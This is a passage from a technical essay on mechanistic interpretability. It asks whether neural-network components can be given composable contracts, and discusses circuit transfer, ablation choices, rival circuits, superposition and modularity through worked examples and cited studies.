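In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to an exchange test inside single networks. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce D. They extracted separate circuits for rare tokens, common tokens, two frequency bands in between and a mixed control, with three runs for each in five models. The 75 circuits had different connections, but circuits from one band generally worked on the others. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. This is good evidence that rare and common tokens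 go through the same computation, but weaker evidence for exchangeable modules, because every part stayed in the network it was trained in.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) comes nearest to a combination test. Its questions took two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to his enemy Scar. Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only for the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases, the model then gave the first step's answer, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar".

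Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all. In three small models, the sum of the neurons' separate effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, although the joint effects were about a fifth smaller than the sums. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold. That is encouraging for premise 3, but Yavuz measured the separate effects on the same question used to test the combinations. The same 12 neurons had much smaller effects on other questions, which a contract would also have to cover.

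### Why nobody can try every combination

Suppose engineers run two components together 300 times on independently chosen inputs and see no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.01$$

so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the pair fails on at most about 1% of such inputs. But a system of 100 components has

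$$\binom{100}{2} = 4{,}950 \text{ pairs} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{100}{3} = 161{,}700 \text{ triples}$$

Testing every pair of 100 components this way takes 1,485,000 runs, and testing every triple takes another 48.5 million. Yavuz's method of trying all subsets is infeasible here because there are about $10^{30}$ subsets.

Engineers can also test the whole system at once, since a single run exercises all the components. Three hundred runs without a failure then bound the system's failure rate at 1%, however many components it has. Developers test networks in roughly this way today. But the bound applies only to that assembly and to inputs of that kind. When engineers replace one component, they have to repeat the tests, which components were supposed to make unnecessary. A rate of 1% is also rather high for many purposes, since it allows 10,000 failures a day in a service that handles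 a million requests a day.

With contracts, engineers can reason about the combinations instead of testing them, and they need only one check for each connection. A simple chain of 100 components has 99 connections. A transformer has many more because of its shared residual stream, but comparing two contracts could still take much less work than 300 runs. This depends on premise 3, because if a third component can make the first two break their contracts, engineers have to test combinations again, and there are far too many to test.

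### Larger networks

Passing a test on a small network is little evidence about premise 4, which concerns effort. Researchers could test that premise by taking a family of models that differ mainly in size, fixing a passing score, and recording the hours of work and computing time needed to reach it for each model. In Shah's best case, a network with ten times as many components takes ten times the effort. If the effort instead grows with the number of pairs of components, it increases about a hundredfold.

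Researchers usually report whether a method worked, not the resources it needed at each model size, so there is little direct evidence of how those needs grow. Makou and colleagues used models from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In all but the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so the method kept working as models grew within that range. But Qwen3-235B is about 170 times as large as the largest of them, and the task was plain copying.

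Automation should reduce the work of identifying circuits. Researchers found the first circuits through many rounds of manual experiments, and programs now do the search. But the number of possible circuits rises combinatorially with a network's depth and width, so a program may find an answer quickly and still leave people with more rival answers to rule out. It isn't clear which effect will be larger.

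### What a description has to beat

A model that solves 95% of arithmetic problems is easy to forecast. Somebody who predicts "correct" every time, without any idea of how the model works, will be right 95% of the time. If a description of its components yields forecasts that are right 96% of the time, the figure sounds impressive, but nearly all of the credit belongs to the record of past behaviour. A fairer measure is the share of the baseline's mistakes that the description removes:

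$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_d - a_b}{1 - a_b}$$

Here $a_d$ is the accuracy of forecasts made from the description, and $a_b$ is the accuracy of forecasts made from past behaviour alone. In the example, the gain is $0.01/0.05$, or one fifth.

The baseline should also be strong. Researchers could train a second network on a large record of the first one's inputs and outputs, with as much computing time as they used to produce the description. This second network may be very hard to beat on familiar inputs. The description is most likely to outperform it on new kinds of input, as with the network that learned leap years from 1901 to 2099. A predictor with only the record would probably guess that the network classifies 2100 as a leap year, while someone who had found an exception for centuries in the weights would predict that it doesn't.

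Few experiments include such a comparison, but *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) does. It found that attention patterns helped predict which bracket-matching rule small transformers would follow, beyond what could be predicted from the training settings alone.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Researchers choose tasks on which they can recognise success, and these tend to be simple. The most studied is indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". Success often means only that the model rates "Mary" above "John", so random guessing would succeed half the time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a circuit for this task with just three connections in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. There is little reason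 to expect such a small circuit for a task like giving medical advice. Letting someone else choose the tasks, or drawing them from real use, would reduce the bias towards simple tasks.

A lenient scoring rule can have the same effect. A circuit is a claim about particular connections, but many researchers test it by keeping every outgoing connection of its parts. Makou and colleagues compared this with a test that kept only the connections in the circuit. The lenient test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

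Testing a description on the same data used to fit it is an old problem with old remedies. Yavuz repeated one experiment on ten new questions and labelled one result exploratory because its cut-off was chosen by looking at the data. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, fixed the analysis plan in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

Researchers should also check that their method gives a negative result when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. Several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

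### What it means to remove a component

The edit test can give opposite results depending on how researchers remove a component. They can set its output to zero (zero ablation), replace it with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or replace it with its value on another input (resample ablation). Zero ablation removes the component's entire contribution, including the part that is the same for every input, which the other two methods preserve.

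In a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons that looked like components storing facts about capitals but showed no sign of carrying information about any particular one. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effects of the 12 neurons added up almost perfectly and carried over to new questions. But giving the neurons their values from a different capital question changed practically nothing. Their activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 between questions, so setting them to zero removed a steady signal that the model needed.

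Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. The original circuit for the John and Mary task recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name when its discoverers mean-ablated everything outside it. With other reasonable choices, such as resampling or ablating connections instead of whole parts, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Even with the original method, the circuit matched the model on average but was far off on many individual sentences.

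Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose weights came from a hand-written program, so its workings were already known. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection counts as essential, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical value, so the connection counts as superfluous. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding methods that rely on resampling against a correct answer based on zero ablation, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both the methods and the correct answer, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

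Asking whether a component is necessary makes little sense without specifying what would replace it. A contract is also incomplete if it doesn't state what the component may assume about the rest of the network. One demanding test, adversarial ablation, searches for the replacement values that make a proposed description fail worst.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A description can survive all these precautions and still have rivals that survive them equally well. Consider a small network that should say yes if exactly one of two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. It has four neurons, and $\sigma$ cuts off values below 0 and above 1:

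$$h_1 = \sigma(A+B), \quad h_2 = \sigma(A+B-1), \quad h_3 = \sigma(A-B), \quad h_4 = \sigma(B-A)$$

The network outputs yes if $h_1 - h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ exceeds 0.5. With $h_3$ and $h_4$ set to zero, the other two neurons still produce the correct output in all four cases by computing "at least one, but not both". With $h_1$ and $h_2$ set to zero instead, the remaining two also do so, but by computing "A without B, or B without A". The two circuits share no neurons, and each has its own simple explanation.

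An engineer who knew only the first circuit might delete it to remove the behaviour, and would find that nothing had changed. The circuits also give different outputs on new inputs. For $A = B = 0.5$, the first outputs 1 (yes) and the second outputs 0 (no). The whole network outputs yes, but nobody could have learned this from the four original cases.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether this sort of ambiguity is typical. They tested whether explanations of networks are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that the field's own criteria could in principle single out one explanation. They trained networks so small, on such simple tasks, that they could list and check every candidate explanation. In general, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Starting from a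 candidate algorithm and looking for the parts of the network that might carry it out did not give a unique answer either.

Toy networks may not be representative, so Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2, using a search that penalised any connection an earlier circuit had already used. They found two circuits for the John and Mary task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were both right on 100% of the examples. The two shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Yavuz found a similar result on a smaller scale with two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where the 12 neurons changed the answer, two separate subsets of them could each change it alone.

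Makou and colleagues offer a reassuring interpretation of such results. Because their 75 circuits could stand in for one another, they argue that search programs sample different circuits from a family of equivalents that all perform the same underlying computation. They also built a task on which small transformers used two different mechanisms. Their method told the two apart, so the result is probably not due to an inability to detect differences.

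Mahale's experiment is harder to fit into that picture. Mahale analysed GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, varying seven choices that an analyst has to make and using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about which layers contribute most to the behaviour and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. When Mahale compared only the layers, among circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits, so the analyses had found something real. But the circuits' agreement in function was barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where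 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

Both findings could be right, because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale mostly changed the method. Li and Subramani also found that the method matters a great deal. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits sharing 23% of their parts, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave circuits sharing 56%. For now, engineers should not assume that circuits from different methods are interchangeable.

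Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what people want the circuits for, and some of it is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so there must be more than one interpretation. For example, CHAR both returns a letter and shifts bits in a machine word, and the two descriptions are compatible.

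A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to work. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge their methods by test tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal. This standard suits composable components rather well, because a contract need not be the only true description of a component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) contains the best objection, which is that a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail at the real goal. In the four-neuron network, for example, both circuits pass on the original inputs, but an engineer who wrote a contract from the second would be wrong about $A = B = 0.5$.

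Chen and colleagues think rival circuits are a normal consequence of how networks store information. They argue mathematically that, under mild assumptions, circuits with little overlap arise from superposition.

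## Superposition and distributed representations as obstacles

Chen and colleagues' rival circuits are one sign of a broader problem. A language model appears to represent far more features than any of its layers has neurons, so features have to share neurons and can interfere with one another. Some forms of sharing are harmless, though, and people often use four different terms for sharing interchangeably.

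### Four terms for shared neurons

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) borrows an example from Thorpe (1989) in which a layer of on/off neurons has to represent four shapes in four colours. The layer could use 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. It could use eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, so that a red square switches on "red" and "square". Or it could number the 16 objects in binary and use only four neurons.

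The two smaller codes behave very differently, though people have called both distributed. In the eight-neuron code, each neuron has one meaning, so someone who knows the eight meanings can read any coloured shape. The neurons in the four-neuron code have no meaning individually, and the layer can represent only one object at a time. If a red square is 0011 and a blue circle is 0101, switching on the neurons for both gives 0111, the code for a third object. Olah describes this as a trade-off. A layer of $m$ on/off neurons can hold either $m$ features that combine freely or up to $2^m$ items that never occur together.

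In the stricter sense, a distributed representation is one in which each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. This alone does no harm to contracts. Suppose feature A adds 0.6 to one neuron and 0.8 to another, while feature B adds 0.8 to the first and −0.6 to the second. If both are present, the neurons hold 1.4 and 0.2. The dot product with A's direction is

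$$0.6 \times 1.4 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 1$$

and the dot product with B's direction is also 1. Both readings are exact because the two directions are at right angles.

The two neurons in this example are polysemantic, meaning each responds to unrelated inputs. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that this can happen without superposition, as it does here. A shortage of neurons isn't the only cause. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activations.

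Superposition requires more features than dimensions. The smallest case is a single neuron whose activation is positive when feature A is present and negative when feature B is. Neither feature is spread over several neurons, so this is superposition without distribution, although *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. Superposition always involves polysemantic neurons, because when features outnumber neurons, at least one neuron must represent more than one feature.

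A layer can hold features in superposition and simply pass them on, but it can also compute in superposition, which means carrying out more non-linear operations than it has neurons for. For example, a small network can learn to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 numbers with 40 neurons, though the obvious method takes two neurons per number.

| Example | Features spread over several neurons | Polysemantic neurons | More features than dimensions | More operations than neurons |
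|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles across two neurons | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two features as the plus and minus of one activation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sixteen objects numbered in binary on four neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Absolute values of more than 40 numbers with 40 neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Finding the right directions is enough to give every feature a perfect contract in the first row's network, but not in the networks in the other rows.

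### Why a network would let its features overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition arises in networks small enough to understand completely. Most of the authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their network receives a list $x$ of $n$ features, squeezes it into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to recover the list:

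$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of directions $i$ and $j$, so it is the amount feature $j$ adds to the reading of feature $i$. When $i$ and $j$ are different, that amount is interference.

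In the training data, each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When all 20 features were nearly always active, a network with 5 dimensions stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features this way, however rare the features were.

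A simple calculation shows why rarity matters so much. Take two equally important on/off features, each present with probability $p$ independently of the other, and one dimension to store them in. A network that stores only the first makes a squared error of 1 whenever the second is present, which averages $p$. Now let the network store them as $+1$ and $-1$. If only the first is present, the second reads $-1$, and the ReLU turns this into a correct 0. Without the ReLU it would remain as an error, which is why the purely linear network gains nothing from overlap. The trouble comes when both are present, because they cancel and both read 0. That is a squared error of 2 with probability $p^2$, so overlap is better when

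$$2p^2 < p \;\Rightarrow\; p < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At $p = 0.01$ the average error is 0.0002 with overlap and 0.01 without. Many things a language model represents are much rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about several members of their own team, whose names presumably make up fewer than one in a million tokens.

### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a dot product of 0.309, and non-neighbouring ones are 144° apart, with a dot product of −0.809.

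Number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon, give every direction length 1, and set every bias to −0.309. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readings are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{feature 1:} &\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 0.309) = 0.691\\
\text{features 2 and 5:} &\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.309 - 0.309) = 0\\
\text{features 3 and 4:} &\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.809 - 0.309) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

Dividing by 0.691 turns the first reading into 1, and the trained network achieves the same effect by making its directions slightly longer. By symmetry, each of the other four features is also recovered exactly when it is the only one active.

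If features 1 and 3 are both active, the readings become

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{features 1 and 3:} &\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 0.809 - 0.309) = 0\\
\text{feature 2:} &\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.309 + 0.309 - 0.309) = 0.309\\
\text{features 4 and 5:} &\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.309 - 0.809 - 0.309) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The output is zero for the two features that are present and 0.309, or 0.45 after rescaling, for the absent feature between them. A better way of reading the layer wouldn't help, because directions 1 and 3 add up to exactly 0.618 times direction 2, so the activations are the same as if feature 2 were present alone at a strength of 0.618. The network does better when the two active features are neighbours, reading both as present but 45% too strong.

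An engineer who tests the five features one at a time will therefore get five perfect results, and might write a contract for each stating that the reading is the feature's true value. Each contract fails when the wrong pair of features occurs together, so premise 3 fails in about the smallest system that can show it. Adding the condition "provided no other feature is active" would make the contracts true, but they would not cover combinations, and each feature's interface would have to include the other four.

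Editing also causes errors. If the engineer tries to delete feature 1 by removing everything along its direction, the other four features are left with one dimension. Features 2 and 3 then point the same way, with lengths of 0.95 and 0.59, so a weakly active feature 2 and a strongly active feature 3 can give a later layer the same input.

The pentagon still gives a lower loss than storing only two of the five features. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, whereas a network that stored just two would miss at least one active feature on 14%.

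### A thousand dimensions

Two dimensions are unusually cramped. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are nearly at right angles. Their dot product is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their contributions to one feature's reading partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of

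$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1000}}$$

With ten other active features this is 0.1, and with a hundred it is 0.32.

Suppose a later layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With ten other features active, interference must reach five standard deviations to cause a mistake, which happens about three times in ten million. With a hundred others active, 1.6 standard deviations are enough, and the reading is wrong about 6% of the time. If the layer stores 100,000 features, that error rate produces nearly 6,000 false alarms, compared with about a hundred features that are actually present.

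A contract for one feature can be excellent or useless depending on how many other features are active. The number of stored features doesn't change the error rate per feature, but it does change the chance that every reading is right at once. With ten active features and 100,000 stored, about 3% of inputs cause a false alarm somewhere. With ten million stored, about 94% do. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives an extreme example, a layer whose expected share of errors is below $10^{-21}$ but which can still fail on most inputs.

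These figures also assume that which features are active is independent of the directions that store them. Someone who knew the directions could instead activate the features that interfere most. Among 100,000 random directions, the ten that overlap most with a given feature together add about 1.25 to its reading, so activating those ten could make an absent feature look more than fully present. *The Ball and the Box* describes this as the distinction between reliability and robustness. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks' vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen input changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

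The directions that represent features in a trained network aren't random. Elhage and colleagues gave some toy networks features that tend to occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals. Where there was room, the networks placed such features nearly at right angles to one another, leaving the overlap mainly between features that rarely occur together. This helps a model's accuracy on familiar inputs but is much less reassuring for prediction, because the interference is concentrated in combinations that were rare in training. An engineer would find that the contracts hold on ordinary data and fail on unusual combinations of features, which are the inputs for which developers most need a forecast. Elhage and colleagues similarly warn that descriptions valid for a narrow range of inputs are not enough for claims about safety.

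### Noise in the connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that superposition also complicates Olah's hope of reading each weight as a connection between two features. In the pentagon, $W^\top W$ has 25 entries. Five each connect a feature to itself, which is the network's whole task. The other 20 are side effects of the features sharing space, but they are still real connections that affect the output.

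Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. They stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, trained the network twice from different random starting points, and compared the results. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one had no relation to those in the other. In this simple case, an analyst could discard the interference weights by ignoring small weights. But when they trained the network on a more complicated task than copying its input, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size. The same overlap appeared in an earlier study of a small language model.

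One principled way to separate interference weights from real ones is to ablate each connection and see whether the loss gets worse. Ten million features would have $10^{14}$ possible connections to test, so Olah and colleagues looked at rules of thumb that need less computation. They suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to analysing whole networks instead of single examples. Their note is explicitly preliminary and leaves open whether researchers can safely ignore these weights when studying a model's goals. The weights can't be ignored when predicting behaviour in general, because they are part of what the network computes.

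### Computing with features that overlap

Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them, because each layer's results become the next layer's inputs. If each layer added its own interference to what it received, a deep network would soon produce only noise.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how a network could avoid this. Their basic task is to compute "A and B" for every pair of on/off features. One neuron can do this for one pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$ is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. But with a separate neuron for each pair, a network would need 499,500 neurons to handle 1,000 features.

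In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron instead receives a random selection of the features, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two of its features are active. To find out whether A and B are both present, a later layer averages the neurons that happen to receive both. With 10,000 neurons, each receiving a tenth of the features, every pair has about 100 neurons in common. The average then behaves as follows:

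- If only A and B are active, all 100 neurons give 1, and the average is 1.
- If only A is active, they all give 0.
- If A and some third feature C are active, about ten of the 100 also receive C and give 1 by mistake, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0.

Ten thousand neurons can thus compute almost half a million pairs, with small errors, as long as few features are active at once.

Hänni and colleagues require something stronger than a small average error. A list of readings $r_k \cdot a$ represents the features $f_k$ with interference $\varepsilon$ if

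$$|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon$$

for every feature $k$ and every permitted input $x$, where an input is permitted if at most $s$ features are active. This is a contract in the full sense, with a stated condition and a guaranteed bound, and it covers combinations of features as well as single ones.

To make such contracts hold over many layers, the construction places an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. The principle is familiar from digital electronics, where a gate that receives 0.9 volts instead of 1 still passes on a clean signal. Two neurons can do this for one reading $z$:

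$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 1.5)$$

The result is exactly 0 for any $z$ up to 0.25 and exactly 1 for any $z$ from 0.75 upwards. But a network in superposition has too few neurons to use two for every feature, so it has to correct the errors in superposition as well. Hänni and colleagues proved that one layer of width $d$ can shrink the interference by a large factor if the interference is already small and there are at most about $d^{1.5}$ features. Alternating these error-correcting layers with layers that compute gates lets a network of width $d$ emulate a circuit of on/off gates whose width is about $d^{1.5}$, for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which few gates are active. For a width of 4,096, $d^{1.5}$ is 262,144, though the theory leaves out constants and logarithmic factors that could change the figure a lot.

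Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. They used a counting argument. A layer of $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, and different sets of functions need different weights, so the weights must hold enough information to specify which functions the layer computes. This limit doesn't apply to storage, and the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width. A catalogue of the features that can be read from a layer could therefore be much longer than the list of features the network can compute with.

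Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to their limit and makes no errors, so any number of layers can be chained together. It assumes that few features are active at once. Allowing $v$ active features multiplies the resources required by a factor on the order of $v \cdot 2^v \log m$, where $m$ is the number of features. The $v \cdot 2^v$ part is 8 for two active features and 10,240 for ten. Other constructions may need fewer resources, but with this one, exact contracts soon become impractical as the number of active features grows.

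What about components larger than a single feature? Suppose that $T$ small networks, each $d$ neurons wide, have to share a large network that is $D$ neurons wide, and that at most $z$ of them are active on any input. A first version of this construction turned out to be wrong for deep networks, because its errors grew too much from layer to layer. The errors come mostly from active circuits whose signals leak into inactive ones and then return in the next layer as noise. A corrected version requires inactive circuits to ignore small disturbances, so that noise can pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using. The typical error in an active circuit at layer $l$, from the second layer on, is then roughly

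$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}}$$

A network 10,000 neurons wide has room for 1,000 separate circuits of width 10. If it holds 10,000 such circuits in superposition and four are active, the formula gives an error of 0.2 at the second layer and 0.6 at the tenth. Without the suppression, the error would more than triple at every layer. Even with it, an error of 0.6 in a signal of size 1 is too large to guarantee how a circuit will behave, so deep networks would have to hold fewer circuits or correct errors more actively.

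This type of noise first appears in the second layer, so it is absent from most experiments on trained toy networks, which have had only one computing layer.

### What trained networks do

A mathematical construction shows what some set of weights could do, but gradient descent may find quite different weights. In 2025 Braun and colleagues built a toy network that appeared to compute 100 separate functions with 50 neurons, suggesting that it had learned computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) found a simpler explanation. The network's design mixed a little of the other inputs into each training target, and the network's performance relied on this mixing. Without it, the network did no better than one that computed 50 of the functions and ignored the rest.

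A month later, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reported that the outcome changes when the loss raises each error to the fourth power instead of squaring it, as is usual. One error of 1 adds 1 to either loss, while fifty errors of 0.2 add 2 to the squared loss but only 0.08 to the fourth-power loss. The squared loss therefore favors getting one function completely wrong, and the fourth-power loss strongly favors spreading small errors over all the functions. Networks trained with the fourth-power loss gave each feature a code word, a small set of neurons that represent it jointly, much as in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) adds that a simple linear readout can decode these code words.

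These two results make it hard to generalise from toy networks to language models, which use yet another kind of loss. Learned solutions can also differ from the theoretical ones on the same task. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network to compute pairs of features and found that it learned dense circuits, whereas the proof uses sparse random selections.

Real language models certainly contain polysemantic neurons, but superposition may not be the cause, since features at right angles to one another can also produce them. The number of features is a better argument for superposition. Adler and Shavit cite a catalogue of about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and its compilers thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Researchers build such catalogues with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express each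 activation vector as a sum of a few directions. Hänni and colleagues are unsure how much they can learn about superposition from this method's success.

They also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, before any training, lets an observer read off whether both features in any pair are present. Researchers can therefore read a concept from a direction that the network never uses. A component defined by such a direction would pass every check of how accurately it reads the concept, but it wouldn't help predict the network's behaviour.

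Evidence of error correction would be more telling, because a network has no obvious need for it unless interference is a problem. In 2023 Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2, where small changes to an activation hardly affected the output. Hänni and colleagues reasonably considered this weak evidence, since a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models respond differently to disturbances along feature directions than along other directions. It fitted the responses with a formula containing an exponent $p$. At $p = 2$ the response can favour no more directions than the layer has dimensions, which is too few under superposition. For directions likely to correspond to features, the fitted exponents stayed above 2 across models, layers and ways of measuring. An exponent above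 2 is necessary for this type of error correction, but it doesn't prove that the correction takes place or show how much interference it removes.

Other findings suggest that some of the overlap reflects relationships between features rather than noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that each strengthens the reading of the other. This reproduces clusters and circles of related features that researchers have seen in real language models, which the older view of interference as pure noise cannot explain. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that features overlap partly because their meanings are related. If the directions for "warm" and "friendly" overlap for that reason, an engineer who strengthens one will also strengthen the other. Forcing the two directions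 to be at right angles would reduce this side effect but might distort what the model has learned about friendliness.

### Costly modules or correctable noise

On a pessimistic reading of superposition, a network owes much of its ability to features sharing neurons, so a network with clean modules would have to be larger to match it. Giving each of 262,144 features its own neuron, for example, would make a layer of 4,096 neurons 64 times as wide. The full weight matrix between two such layers would be 4,096 times as large.

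That calculation overstates the problem in one respect. A neuron that computes "A and B" needs only two incoming weights, so nearly all the entries in the large matrix would be zero. Elhage and colleagues note that the real constraint is the amount of arithmetic, which rises with the number of neurons in standard designs but not necessarily in others. Training networks with mostly zero weights is one attempt to exploit this. The computational burden of dedicated neurons thus comes partly from current architectures and hardware, and premise 4 could be more plausible under different ones.

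On the optimistic reading, superposition is bounded noise, and a network that corrects it can have composable parts without giving up any sharing. The mathematics supports this reading. If one layer guarantees errors below $\varepsilon$ and the next tolerates errors up to $\varepsilon$, an engineer can chain the guarantees as with ordinary software contracts. The pentagon shows that errors in some arrangements cannot be corrected, but it packs its features far more tightly than the theorems allow.

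The weak point of these guarantees is that they all hold only when few features are active. No single component can ensure this, because the number depends on the input and on all the other components. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. An engineer could in principle count the active features while the model runs and stop trusting the guarantees when the count gets too high. But the engineer would first have to know what the features are, and a count would miss a small set of features whose directions overlap badly.

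For large language models, superposition looks like a serious obstacle to contracts for single features, but a less serious one for components that spread each signal over many neurons and regularly remove noise from it. The corrected construction for packing small circuits into a large network also depends on each circuit using only a small share of the network's neurons, because every connection that carries a signal also carries noise.

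## Whether ordinary training produces separable parts

The construction for packing many small circuits into one network starts from circuits that are already separate. Nobody designs the circuits that gradient descent finds, so researchers have to test whether those are separate too. Most of the tests use small networks and artificial tasks, so that the researchers know which parts a sensible engineer would have built.

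### Wiring and function

A network can be modular in two senses. It is structurally modular if its neurons fall into groups with dense connections inside each group and few between groups, and functionally modular if its neurons fall into groups that each do one job. A network can have either kind of modularity without the other.

A network can be modular in function without being modular in structure. Suppose one group of neurons works out whether a year is divisible by 4 and another works out whether it is divisible by 100. We could add pairs of neurons whose activations are always identical to the first group, and connect each pair to every neuron in the second group, one with weight $+1$ and the other with weight $-1$. The signals cancel, so both groups still do their separate jobs. But someone who looked only at the connections would see strong links between the groups and might mistake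 them for a single group.

Béna and Goodman (2021) give an example of structure without function in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. Their network had two groups of 100 neurons, and each group received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group therefore needed only to recognise its own digit and send the other group one bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

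Béna and Goodman varied $p$, the fraction of all possible connections between the groups that the network could use. They measured structure with a standard score, $Q$, which is the share of connections that lie inside the groups minus the share expected if the same connections were rewired at random:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

With two equal groups, $Q$ runs from 0, when everything connects to everything, to 0.5, when there are no connections between the groups. For one of their three measures of function, they froze the trained groups and retrained a narrow readout to name either a group's own digit or the other group's. A specialised group should do well on its own digit and badly on the other.

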